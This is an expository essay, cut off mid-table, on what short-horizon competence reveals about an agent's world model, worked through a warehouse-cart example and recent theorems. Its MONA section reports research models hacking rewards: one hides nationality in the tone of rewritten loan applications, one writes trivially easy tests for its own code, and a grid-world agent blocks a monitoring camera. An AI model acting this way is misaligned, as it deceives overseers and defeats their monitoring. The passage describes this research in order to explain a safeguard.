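# What narrow or short-sighted competence shows about an agent's world model

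## Agents, goals and world models

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. A world model is information about how the agent's surroundings respond to those actions. For example, a driver who knows that a certain car pulls left under hard braking has a small part of a world model. Engineers sometimes build a world model into an agent as a separate component. Many agents have no such component and learn their behaviour by trial and error. Researchers have long disagreed about how much these agents must still learn about how their world works.

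What an agent's competence shows about its world model bears on what else the agent could do. Unlike a few habits, accurate information about the consequences of actions is, at least in principle, enough to pursue goals that nobody has yet set. Researchers have recently proved that some kinds of broad competence require an accurate world model. Most records of competence are narrower than those proofs assume, covering short tasks and a handful of goals, usually in familiar situations. It is less clear what such a record shows about an agent's world model, and the answer depends a good deal on how "goal" and "model" are defined.

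### A world with three states

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses definitions that assume very little about the agent. The environment is a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for what follows each action in each state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.

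For example, a cart in a small warehouse can be in one of three places (Dock, Hall or Shelf), and its drive has two gears, *fast* and *slow*. Using the same gear in the same place does not always take the cart to the same next place.

| Cart is at | Gear | Chance that Dock is next | Chance that Hall is next | Chance that Shelf is next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | *fast* | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Dock | *slow* | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
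| Hall | *fast* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hall | *slow* | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shelf | *fast* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shelf | *slow* | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

These eighteen numbers fully describe how this world behaves. (Each row adds up to 1, so twelve of them determine the other six.) Richens and colleagues also assume that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities do not change over time, that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and that the agent can always see which state it is in. The warehouse meets all these conditions.

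### Goals, depth and failure

The agent is whatever picks the gear. Formally, it is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a stated goal and returns an action. The definition doesn't specify how the rule works inside, so it could be a neural network or a sheet of instructions. The rule may also ignore most of its input. For example, "always *fast*" is a goal-conditioned policy, though it does badly at many goals.

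The simplest goals name a state to reach and a time limit. A "next" goal requires the very next state to be the right one, while an "eventually" goal allows any amount of time. With the cart at Dock and the goal "next, Shelf", *fast* succeeds with probability 0.6 and *slow* with probability 0.2. If the goal is instead "eventually, Shelf", the choice of gear no longer affects the chance of success. From Dock and from Hall, either gear has at least a one-in-five chance of reaching Shelf at each step, so every rule for choosing gears eventually gets the cart there with probability 1.

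Goals can also be sequences, such as "eventually Hall, then Shelf next, then Hall next". The cart is sure to reach Hall eventually. From there its best chance of reaching Shelf next is 0.9, and from Shelf its best chance of reaching Hall next is 0.8, both with *slow*. The best possible chance of completing the whole sequence is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Richens and colleagues define sequences so that missing one sub-goal fails the whole sequence. A cart that reaches Hall and then slips back to Dock has failed, even if it later returns to Hall and reaches Shelf. Without that rule, an agent could repeat the hard part until it worked, and its success would be much weaker evidence about the odds at each step.

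Finally, a goal can offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how hard the repair is and how likely the robot is to find an engineer. In the warehouse, an either-or goal might be "start with *fast* and have Shelf come next, or start with *slow* and have Hall come next". The first alternative succeeds with probability 0.6 and the second with 0.8. An agent that does well at this goal starts with *slow*, and its choice gives an observer evidence about which of the two transition probabilities is larger.

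The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals that it requires in sequence. If a goal has alternatives, its depth is that of the alternative with the longest sequence. Depth is different from duration. "Eventually, Shelf" has depth one, no matter how long the cart takes to reach the shelf. The either-or goal above has depth two, because each alternative contains a first action and a next state, but it ends after a single step.

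To measure how well an agent does, Richens and colleagues compare it with the best that any agent could do in the same environment. The failure rate, δ, is the shortfall as a fraction of the best possible chance:

δ = 1 − (the agent's chance of success) / (the best possible chance of success)

An agent that starts with *fast* on the either-or goal succeeds with probability 0.6 where 0.8 was possible. That is a quarter less than the best possible, so δ = 0.25. An agent with δ = 0 may still fail most of the time, if the goal is so hard that no agent could do better. Calculating δ from a raw success rate therefore takes some knowledge of the environment. A claim of competence consists of a bound on δ and the greatest depth up to which that bound holds.

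### What counts as a world model

In this setting, a world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities with bounded error. An estimate for the warehouse is a world model with error 0.05 if all eighteen numbers in the table are within 0.05 of their true values. An error bound of 1 is useless, because any two probabilities differ by at most 1.

Many researchers use "world model" for something weaker. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define it as a representation of the current state of the world that a simple function can read from a network's internal activity. They deliberately leave out any ability to simulate the results of actions. One of their examples is a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron turned out to track whether the reviewer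 was pleased. That neuron carries no information about the effects of any action.

Suppose the cart has an internal register that always correctly reads Dock, Hall or Shelf. The cart then has a representation of the state, but it may have no information about what *fast* does at Hall. Keeping such a register would be easy in the warehouse, because the cart observes its location directly. To exclude trivial cases like this, Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could have extracted the same information directly from the network's input. Evidence that an agent keeps track of where it is therefore does not settle whether it has a world model in the stronger sense. From here on, "world model" refers only to estimates of transition probabilities.

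### Robots without models, regulators with trivial ones

The dispute over whether an agent needs a model is older than any of these definitions. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) described a series of mobile robots that operated unsupervised in ordinary offices. Brooks built them from many activity-producing parts that ran in parallel, each sensing and acting on the world directly and communicating little with the others. The work is remembered for the slogan that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot that can look again does not need to keep a copy of what it saw. Brooks's own position may have been milder than the slogan. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later passage in which Brooks remarks that critics often took the paper to advocate no representation at all.

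In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby had already published a cybernetics paper whose title made the opposite claim: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports that the paper has over 1,700 citations. If the title were true, Brooks's robots and every thermostat would have to contain models.

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) explains what Conant and Ashby's paper proves. A system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome. A good regulator keeps the outcome as predictable as possible, which formally means minimizing the outcome's entropy. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another for the same system state, it could make outcomes more predictable overall by always producing whichever of the two is more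 common. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each system state. It may still vary its response among several that lead to the same outcome, but that variation is unnecessary and can be removed. The regulator's response is then a fixed function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

But a constant function is also a fixed function. Suppose the outcome to keep steady is the cart's temperature, and *slow* holds it at the same value everywhere in the warehouse. Then "always *slow*" is a perfect regulator with no unnecessary variation, so it qualifies as a model of the warehouse. Replacing every number in the table would leave the rule unchanged, so the rule can hardly contain information about those numbers. Richens and colleagues raise the same objection. Wentworth points to a regulator that copies the system's state to its output, and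 notes that the proof assumes the regulator knows that state perfectly, so it has nothing to work out. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem applies only to good regulators without unnecessary complexity.

There are two quite different repairs. Virgo and colleagues keep the word "every" but no longer require the model to be substantial. They prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently, but the beliefs may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has one internal state and no dynamics. An observer can credit it with the single unchanging belief that things are in the range where doors stay open. At the other extreme is a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, whose attributed beliefs change with the evidence. This repair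 seems the right way to deal with Brooks's robots as counterexamples, but it means we can no longer infer from success that an agent has a model worth having.

Wentworth's repair keeps a substantial notion of a model but makes the task more demanding. The regulator now receives information in two rounds. It must decide what to remember from the first round before it learns, in the second, which of many "games" it has to play. If the games are varied enough that any difference in what the first round implies about the system would change the best move in at least one of them, the regulator must remember every such difference. If it must also use as little memory as possible, it keeps exactly the probability distribution over the system's states that the first round supports. The regulator needs this model because it does not know in advance which game it will play, so a regulator with a single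 fixed game has no comparable reason to keep one.

Later that year, in *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth named this kind of result and asked other researchers for more. A selection theorem describes what sort of agent a process such as natural selection or machine learning will favour in a broad class of environments, including whether that agent has a world model and what form it takes. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth gives the good regulator theorem "zero credit" as an answer to whether agents contain models, because it shows only that a regulator behaves as if it had one.

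### What the newer theorems leave open

Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent keeps its failure rate below a fixed bound on a sufficiently rich set of multi-step goals, its policy determines the environment's transition probabilities to within an error that shrinks as the goals get deeper. They also proved that even a policy that is optimal for all myopic goals, those that the next state either meets or misses, puts no limit on the value of any single transition probability.

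These results also concern behaviour. Richens and colleagues say that the model is present in the policy in the sense that someone with access to the agent's choices could calculate it, and that they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. That would still fall short of Wentworth's strictest standard. It is nonetheless a large improvement on the good regulator theorem of 1970, because the recovered model is a set of specific numbers about the environment, which a constant policy such as "always *slow*" will not yield. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the approach to agents that choose partly at random and do well only on average. Nayebi also connects these results to the old problem with the good regulator theorem, noting that constant policies can be enough for immediate control but fail once a task demands coordination over several steps.

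Someone assessing a real agent usually has neither a rich set of deep goals nor a proof. Suppose they have only a log of a thousand starts from Dock with the goal "next, Shelf". The cart chose *fast* every time and reached Shelf about six hundred times. No agent could be expected to do better, so its failure rate on this goal is zero. Either the rule "always *fast*" or a planner with the whole table in memory would have produced this log. Given the same goal at Hall, the rule would choose *fast*, which succeeds half the time, and the planner would choose *slow*, which succeeds nine times in ten, but the log contains no starts from Hall. The log is not evidence against the planner, because, as Richens and colleagues point out, an agent may have information about its environment that its performance does not reveal. The practical question is which of the eighteen numbers an agent's policy must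 reflect to achieve a limited record of success, and how accurately.

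## Describing what the agent can do

Both a one-line rule and a planner could have produced the log from Dock. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes the general problem that different internal processes can lead to the same choice. So the first step is to write down what the agent can do without assuming anything about how it does it. For example, we can write "From Dock, the cart reaches Shelf within three steps in 95% of trials" instead of "The cart plans its route to Shelf", which already contains a guess about the mechanism.

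A usable description of what an agent can do covers how many different goals it can achieve, how many steps those goals can take, in which states and environments it succeeds, and how often it fails. These can vary independently. A chess program may look many moves ahead, but it has one goal and one environment. A voice assistant that can switch on any of forty lamps has forty goals, but each takes only one step.

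### Goals, surroundings and failures

Pursuing a variety of goals is different from coping with a variety of surroundings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats the environment and the task as separate variables and defines a generalist agent's objective as an average over both. A robot that does thirty chores in one kitchen could have the same score as a robot that does one chore in thirty kitchens. Success at new chores in a familiar kitchen is task generalization, and success in new kitchens is domain generalization. Richens and colleagues argue that domain generalization requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than task generalization, so a single average over the two loses information about what the agent knows of its environment.

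Even within one environment, the record should list the states in which the agent had to act. A skilled agent tends to stay out of trouble, so its log may contain hardly any trials that begin in trouble.

Average and worst-case failure rates can also differ greatly. Suppose an agent attempts a hundred goals, does as well as possible on 96 of them and never achieves the other four. Its average failure rate is 0.04 and its worst is 1. A second agent with δ = 0.04 on every goal has the same average, but only the second has the kind of worst-case bound that the main theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes.

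### Depth and deadlines

"How many steps ahead" could refer to depth or to the horizon, which is the number of time steps. A goal with no time limit, such as "eventually, Hall", requires no foresight if the environment is finite and every state is reachable from every other, even though it allows more time than "next, Hall".

To see why, consider an agent that picks every action at random. From any state, some sequence of actions has a positive chance of leading to the target, and the shortest such sequence is no longer than the number of states, N. The random agent has a positive chance of happening to pick that sequence. Let p be its chance of reaching the target within N steps from the least favourable starting state. Its chance of missing the target throughout k successive stretches of N steps is then at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The random agent therefore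 reaches the target with probability 1, and its failure rate is 0. (Richens and colleagues consider only deterministic agents, but a fixed list of actions in which every finite sequence keeps recurring works just as well.)

Greater depth does not necessarily help. A sequence of ten "eventually" goals has depth ten, yet the random agent completes it with certainty. If the cart could fall off a ramp and never climb back, random driving would sometimes leave it stuck, and reaching Hall eventually would be evidence of skill.

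A deadline also changes the best policy. If the cart starts at Shelf and must reach Hall in time, it should use *slow* at every step.

| Deadline | Best possible chance | Chance with random gears | Failure rate (δ) of random gears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 2 steps | 0.960 | 0.730 | 0.240 |
| 3 steps | 0.992 | 0.843 | 0.151 |
| 5 steps | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.041 |
| 10 steps | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
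| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The values of 1.000 are rounded. The contrast is even sharper for the rule "always *fast*", whose failure rate is 1 with the one-step deadline, because *fast* at Shelf always leads to Dock, and 0 with no deadline.

In the goal language of Richens and colleagues, a deadline adds depth. "Hall within three steps" means Hall next, or any state and then Hall, or any two states and then Hall, so it is an either-or goal of depth three. A ten-step deadline likewise has depth ten, yet random driving almost always meets it. A figure for depth is hard to interpret unless the record also gives a random agent's score on the same goals. The record should also show whether the agent could tell how much time was left, because, as Zhu notes, a policy for a finite horizon may depend on time. For example, a gamble that is foolish with ten steps left may be the best option with one.

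### One-step training and one-step tasks

Developers usually know the number of steps over which they rewarded an agent during training, but the agent's horizon may be longer, because short-sighted training can produce an agent that succeeds over long horizons. Language models are the most familiar example. Much of their training consists of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, and each prediction takes one step.

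Choosing the right action for a one-step goal reveals less about an agent's world model than predicting the action's outcome. Given the goal "next, Shelf" at Dock, a competent cart picks *fast*, which shows only that *fast* is at least as likely as *slow* to lead to Shelf. A predictor of what follows *fast* at Dock must output a whole row of the warehouse table: 0.1 for Dock, 0.3 for Hall and 0.6 for Shelf. Someone with all the rows can combine them to predict further ahead. For example, the chance that *fast* and then *slow* take the cart from Dock to Shelf is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.29.

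A language model similarly assigns a probability to every next token, given the text so far. If we treat the text so far as the state, these are transition probabilities, and multiplying them gives the probability of any longer passage. A good next-token predictor is therefore a transition model of text. The forum post *Myopia Mythology* makes the more general point that a world model is myopic, because it answers each question individually.

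A good model of text may be a poor model of what the text describes. Zhu points out that next-token prediction can teach different things depending on the context. A model needs some information about falling objects to continue "she let go of the glass and it", but information about what people do to continue "the glass was slipping, so she". Yet a model can predict text well and still have an incoherent map of the places the text is about.

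### Do language models plan ahead?

Each token a language model writes becomes part of its next state, so the model is choosing actions as well as predicting. An ideal predictor would write as if it had planned. Poets who intend to end a line on "rabbit" choose the earlier words to suit, so the correct probabilities for those words already reflect the ending. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) cites a proof by Blondel and colleagues that next-token prediction is equivalent to modelling whole sequences. It adds that researchers have mostly observed short-term planning in practice.

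*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the computation at each position in the text can use stored results from earlier positions. During training, reducing the error at a later position therefore also changes the computation at earlier ones. Earlier results may help with later tokens because the network has learned to compute something only for its later use, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, or because whatever helps with the current token happens to help with later ones too, which they call breadcrumbs. To separate these explanations, they trained some networks "myopically", blocking the changes that later errors would make to the computation at earlier positions.

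In an artificial task that rewarded advance computation, an ordinary network reached an error of 0.003, while a myopic one reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The gap was much smaller on real text. A network of the GPT-2 design had a prediction loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, against 5.33 for a network that could not use earlier positions. So even strictly short-sighted training reduced predictive skill only slightly at that scale. This advance computation, called pre-caching, became more important as networks grew, and Wu and colleagues judged it no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

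*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) examines where features with no immediate use come from. One case is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and that also represents squares with no bearing on the next legal move. For those squares, the direct training signal from the next move had no clear effect. Pre-caching, in which the network computes information that is useful for later predictions, contributed to the features. So did the network's use of the same weights at every position, which carries a feature learned where it is useful over to positions where it is not. The total influence of training was still weaker for these squares than for squares that mattered immediately, which may help explain why other researchers found the network's representation of the board fragile.

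A model can store something useful for later without planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. In one test, models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an", which depends on the coming word, "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model usually chose "an" where it was needed, while the smallest one tested always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely.

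The results were weaker for rhyming couplets, which require planning over a whole line. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models often ended the second line on the new rhyme. But the earlier words in the second line suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When they pushed each model's internal activity towards a different rhyme at the end of the first line, both the final word of the second line and the words before it changed. They also took second lines out of context, deleted the last word and had the model fill it in again. Every model restored the intended rhyme family more often than chance. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal and present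 from 1 billion parameters. Part of the disagreement is probably about the standard of proof, since beating chance is easier than showing that a redirected line suits its new ending better than the old line did.

A model may also contain information about a future word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in large models from three families. Replacing that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme redirected the ending in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout. An evaluator who scored only the finished couplets would have missed this difference.

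How far ahead the internal information reaches also depends on the task. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined reasoning that models write out before answering. For the next two tokens, a probe trained on the model's internal activity had the correct token among its top five guesses more than half the time. Models showed longer foresight only in tasks whose reasoning followed a regular pattern. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found a short horizon in grammar tasks and a longer one in path-finding.

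These experiments do not establish a limit on what language models can achieve over many steps. They test planning inside the network, and a model that writes out a plan and then follows it needs much less of that. The kind of training may also affect how well a model plans. As Hanna and Ameisen note, next-token training supplies the correct word even when the model would have got it wrong, so poor planning is penalized little. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, so a bad start can lower its reward. A description of the agent should record the horizon over which it succeeded in tests and whether it could write down intermediate steps.

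### Foresight supplied by an overseer

Developers can also make training short-sighted on purpose and add the foresight separately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this as a safeguard against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages actions that pay off later, so an agent may find a multi-step hack that no human overseer understands. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", training credits each action only with its immediate reward and an approval score. The score is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

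immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Suppose the warehouse cart starts at Dock and earns a reward only if it is at Shelf exactly two steps later. Neither gear earns anything on the first step, so purely myopic training gives the cart no reason to prefer one. An overseer who knows the table can calculate that starting with *slow* gives a 0.72 chance of earning the reward, all of it by way of Hall, and starting with *fast* only 0.33. If the overseer uses these numbers as approval scores, the cart learns to start with *slow*. It then behaves as though it had looked two steps ahead, although the overseer made that calculation and the cart only has to store "at Dock, *slow*" for the first step.

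Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In one, a language model first rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten versions. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten applications and use it in its decisions. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to do this, and its decisions were roughly as accurate as they could be without knowing nationality.

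In another setting, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. After ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were trivially easy to pass. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but better on a separate, high-quality set. The last setting was a small grid world where a camera monitored a hole and ended the episode when a box went in. Agents that optimized over a long enough horizon blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one, as intended.

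In the grid world, when the overseer had poorer foresight and so gave noisier approval scores, the agent needed a longer optimization horizon to perform well. In the loan task, the hidden use of nationality returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results a frozen model achieved by finishing the task.

A MONA agent may have a training horizon of one step and still succeed at long tasks. Its success probably extends about as far as the overseer's understanding did, so the record should list the situations the overseer's approval covered.

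### A completed record

Richens and colleagues trained a small agent to test their theory. The agent is a good example because its average and worst-case results differ so much.

| What to record | Entry for the test agent |
|---|---|
| Environment | One randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which most transitions never occur |
| Training | Experience collected by acting at random in that environment |
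| Goals | Many composite goals, built from sequences and alternatives |
| Steps ahead | Sequences of sub-goals, including some of depth 50 |
| Range tested | The environment it trained in |
| Average failure rate | At most 0.04 up to a certain depth, which rose with the amount of training |
| Worst failure rate | 1 for some goals, at every depth and amount of training tested |

This agent would look excellent if judged only by its average and useless if judged only by its worst case. The most valuable addition would be a list of the goals at which it failed completely. If those goals all involved the same few states, the agent might lack information about those states. If they were scattered across the environment, it might instead mishandle long sequences.

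## What one-step competence shows

Suppose a record covers only one-step goals, and from every place in the warehouse the cart reaches whichever place is its goal as often as any cart could. The main theorem of Richens and colleagues does not help in judging this record, because its bound on the error of the recovered model has n − 1 in the denominator, where n is the depth of the goals. At depth one, the bound allows any error. That could mean that short-sighted agents need no world model, or only that the proof method is too weak to find the one they have. Richens and colleagues proved Theorem 2 to settle the question.

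### The myopia theorem

A myopic goal has the form "the next state lies in the set y". The set could contain only Shelf, or both Dock and Shelf, in which case reaching either one satisfies the goal. Joining two myopic goals with "or" produces another myopic goal, whose set is the union of their sets. (A goal may also name the action to take on arrival, but the agent controls that action, so only the state is uncertain.) For every current state and every set y, an optimal myopic agent picks an action that maximizes the probability that the next state lies in y.

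According to Theorem 2, the choices of an optimal myopic agent put no non-trivial bound on any transition probability. An observer could know what the cart would do for every myopic goal in every place, and each of the eighteen numbers in the warehouse table, taken alone, could still have any value between 0 and 1. (An observer who always guesses 0.5 will never be wrong by more than 0.5, but that guess uses no evidence from the cart.)

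The proof starts from what the agent needs in order to choose well, which is only the name of the best action for each state s and set y:

best action for (s, y) = the action a that maximizes P(next state in y | s, a)

For the warehouse, these names fit on a card.

| Cart is at | Dock next | Hall next | Shelf next | Dock or Hall next | Dock or Shelf next | Hall or Shelf next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
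| Dock | *fast* | *slow* | *fast* | *slow* | *fast* | *slow* |
| Hall | *fast* | either | *slow* | *fast* | either | *slow* |
| Shelf | *fast* | *slow* | either | either | *fast* | *slow* |

A cart that looks up its gear on this card is optimal for every myopic goal, even though the card contains no probabilities. The card does need a separate entry for each set, because the entries for single locations don't always determine the entry for a set of them. At Dock, *fast* is better for reaching Dock and *slow* is better for reaching Hall, but either gear could be better for reaching "Dock or Hall".

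Richens and colleagues then consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every action there is equally good for every set, so any card, including the one above, describes an optimal myopic agent. The shared probabilities can be anything. For example, both gears might take the cart from Dock to Shelf with probability 0.02, or both with probability 0.98. The card fits all of these environments, so we cannot tell from it which one the cart is in.

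There is an exception at the extremes. Two identical gears cannot keep the cart at Dock with probability exactly 1, because the cart could then never leave, and the theorem assumes that every state is reachable from every other. But they can keep it there with probability 0.999, so the exception gives no useful bound.

### Does the proof depend on ties?

An environment where no choice matters is an odd basis for a proof. Either of two assumptions would rule out this environment. An observer might know that the actions differ. Nayebi, for instance, assumes that in at least one state two actions have different effects. Or the agent might report its ties honestly, as with "either" on the card. The environment with identical gears then no longer fits the card, where *fast* is listed as strictly better for getting from Dock to Shelf.

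The theorem survives this objection almost intact. Richens and colleagues do not give the argument, but it follows from their definitions. Take the true transition probabilities P, and choose any distribution q that gives every state some chance of coming next. Now build a new environment that usually ignores the action and draws the next state from q, but with a small probability ε behaves like the true one:

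P_new(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) q(s′) + ε P(s′ | s, a)

When we compare two actions a and b for any set y, the part that comes from q cancels:

P_new(y | s, a) − P_new(y | s, b) = ε [P(y | s, a) − P(y | s, b)]

Every strict preference and every tie therefore stays the same, so even an agent that ranked all its actions for every set would give the same rankings in both environments. But each individual probability is now close to q. By choosing q, we can set any one of them to any value strictly between 0 and 1, as long as ε is smaller than that value's distance from both 0 and 1.

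At Dock, for example, let q be 0.9 for Dock, 0.05 for Hall and 0.05 for Shelf, and let ε be 0.1.

| Gear at Dock | Chance that Dock is next | Chance that Hall is next | Chance that Shelf is next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *fast*, true warehouse | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| *slow*, true warehouse | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| *fast*, new warehouse | 0.82 | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| *slow*, new warehouse | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.065 |

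In the new warehouse, the cart stays at Dock about four times in five, whichever gear it uses. The chance that *fast* leads to Shelf has dropped from 0.6 to 0.105. Every entry in the top row of the card is still correct.

Strict preferences add a little information. If *fast* is strictly better than *slow* for reaching Shelf, then the chance of reaching Shelf cannot be 0 with *fast* or 1 with *slow*, but each chance taken alone could still be any other value.

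### Comparisons between actions

A myopic policy does show how actions compare. An optimal agent whose goal is to reach the set y picks an action that is most likely to lead into y, and if its goal is to reach anything except y, it picks one that is least likely to. These choices give the full ranking when there are two actions, but they may not determine the order of the middle ones when there are more.

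This is compatible with the theorem because the theorem concerns one number at a time. A point in a square can represent both numbers, with its horizontal position giving the chance of reaching Shelf with *fast* and its vertical position the chance with *slow*. Learning that *fast* is better removes the half of the square above the diagonal. This is information, and one could measure it in bits, but the remaining triangle is as wide and as high as the square, so the comparison alone bounds neither number. If the observer learns one of the numbers another way, such as from the odds of a lottery, the comparison bounds the other.

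An observer can estimate that number from a log of outcomes. In the thousand starts from Dock, *fast* reached Shelf about six hundred times, which gives an estimate of 0.6. The estimate would be just as good if the cart had chosen its gears by coin toss. But if the observer has good reason to think that the cart is optimal for this goal, they can also infer that *slow*, which the cart never used, would reach Shelf at most about 60% of the time.

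A firm can also choose the right customers for an offer without accurately estimating the offer's effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, describe a firm that wants to target everyone whose chance of buying would rise by at least 1%. If the true rise for one customer is 5%, an estimate of 20% still leads to the right decision, even though it is further off than an estimate of 0.5%, which leads to the wrong one. They argue that predicting the size of effects is a more general problem than deciding whom to treat, so a model trained directly on the decision can make better use of limited data. By the same reasoning, training an agent only on one-step choices may do little to make its probability estimates accurate. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) still argues for estimating effects, partly because knowing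 how uncertain an estimate is helps a decision maker rule out useless options with confidence.

### Two worlds with the same best choices

A smaller example shows how much two environments can differ while having the same best myopic choices. Each environment has one state with two actions, a and b, and three possible next states. In the wide-gap world, a leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and b with probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). In the narrow-gap world, the probabilities are (0.41, 0.30, 0.29) for a and (0.39, 0.305, 0.305) for b. This table covers every set of next states for which the choice could matter.

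| Next state must be | Wide gap: a | Wide gap: b | Best | Narrow gap: a | Narrow gap: b | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | a | 0.410 | 0.390 | a |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | b | 0.300 | 0.305 | b |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | b | 0.290 | 0.305 | b |
| 1 or 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | a | 0.710 | 0.695 | a |
| 1 or 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | a | 0.700 | 0.695 | a |
| 2 or 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | b | 0.590 | 0.610 | b |

The best choices are the same in both worlds. An agent could use the narrow-gap numbers in the wide-gap world and still choose optimally for every myopic goal in this state, even though some of those numbers would be wrong by almost 0.2. So an agent can make perfect one-step choices in a state while its model is inaccurate in that same state.

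Real agents are not perfect, and even a small failure rate can prevent an observer from telling which action is better. In the narrow-gap world, an agent that ignores its goal and always picks a has a failure rate below 0.05 on every line of the table, and so does one that always picks b. If an observer knows only that the agent's failure rate is at most δ, then seeing it pick a shows that the chance of success with a is at least (1 − δ) times the chance with b. When the actions are this similar, each meets that condition relative to the other, so it holds whichever one the agent picks.

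A single question is enough to tell the two worlds apart. Does action a lead to state 1 more often than not? In the wide-gap world it does, with probability 0.6, and in the narrow-gap world it does not, with probability 0.41. A myopic goal cannot pose this question, because it sets one target and lets the agent compare different actions. Here the comparison is between two outcomes of the same action. The following either-or goal does pose it:

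- start with a, eventually take a in the original state, and have state 1 come next; or
- start with b, eventually take a in the original state, and have state 2 or 3 come next.

The agent's first action only signals which alternative it is pursuing. An optimal agent starts with action *a* in the wide-gap world, where the alternatives succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and with *b* in the narrow-gap world, where the probabilities are 0.41 and 0.59. In either world, starting with the wrong action lowers the chance of success by about a third from the best possible. Any agent that follows a fixed rule and has a failure rate below 0.3 on this goal must therefore start differently in the two worlds. One of the procedures that Richens and colleagues use to recover transition probabilities begins with this same choice. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial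 Observability and Stochasticity*, likewise uses a single either-or goal to find out whether a transition probability is above or below one half.

This goal has depth three, but separating the worlds doesn't require the extra time. A depth-two goal that ends after one step also separates them: "start with a and have state 1 next, or start with b and have state 1 or 3 next". In the wide-gap world, starting with a succeeds with probability 0.6 and starting with b with probability 0.5, so an optimal agent starts with a. In the narrow-gap world, the probabilities are 0.41 and 0.695, so it starts with b. The theorem does not cover this goal because the goal attaches a different target to each action. Someone who reads that an agent is competent at "one-step tasks" should check whether those tasks had this form.

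Nayebi uses "myopic" in a looser sense than Theorem 2. Nayebi writes that purely myopic goals, with n = 1, do not require accurate world modelling. But n counts attempts at a transition, and the goals with one attempt include the question of whether that transition happens more often than not. An agent that is optimal for those goals therefore reveals whether each transition's probability is above or below one half. That may be too crude to count as accurate, but it is more than Theorem 2 allows for goals that are myopic in the stricter sense.

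### The same card, a different plan

The missing sizes matter once a task takes two steps. Every entry on the original card is correct for the warehouse below. The row for each gear at Dock is the same as before, and the other rows are different.

| Cart is at | Gear | Chance that Dock is next | Chance that Hall is next | Chance that Shelf is next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | *fast* | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
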